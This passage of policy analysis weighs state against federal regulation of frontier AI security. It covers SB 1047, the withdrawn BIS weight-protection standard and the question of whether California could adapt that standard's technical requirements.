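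Lofgren's statement that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance" was also accurate when she made it. The Biden administration issued its diffusion rule less than four months later. But she could not promise that federal policy would keep moving in the same direction. Officials wrote the rule without a vote in Congress, and their successors needed only an announcement to stop enforcing it. California's legislature, by contrast, would have had to pass another law to repeal SB 1047.

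Kwon argued for OpenAI that federal agencies were better placed to manage security risks, and the record partly supports this. Officials at BIS wrote a more useful standard for protecting weights than California's legislators did, and Commerce could act against Mythos in a way that no state could. But the federal government has known how to write a general standard since at least January 2025 and has not applied one to domestic developers.

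Supporters of federal control can fairly point out that two years is a short time for major legislation. The EU needed more than three years for its AI Act, and some of the American proposals have support from both parties. Congress may yet pass a strong law in 2027. That possibility is a better reason for a state to write its law so that a federal standard can replace it, as SB 1047 did in part, than to have no rule in the meantime. A foreign intelligence service that copies a model in 2026 will keep it whatever Congress does later.

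There is also little sign that a state duty would have interfered with federal policy. A reasonable state rule would have served the same aims as Trump's June order and section 1513. A state standard would have interfered only if it were so strict that it slowed developers more than the federal government wanted. That is a real possibility, given that Congress told the Secretary of Defense to consider such a slowdown.

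State legislation may have encouraged federal action, though it was probably not the main cause. Obernolte and Trahan published their draft after Illinois legislators had passed a frontier AI bill, and the appeal to uniformity makes sense only because states had begun to act. But Bullock dates the change in Washington's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its unusual hacking abilities.

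The withdrawn BIS standard could still be useful to a state, because its requirements for dedicated machines, limits on outgoing data and yearly certificates do not depend on the weights leaving the country. California could not copy the export licence, but it could use these technical requirements as a starting point for a domestic security standard. That would reduce the uncertainty about what "reasonable" protection means and draw on the federal expertise that OpenAI said a state lacked.
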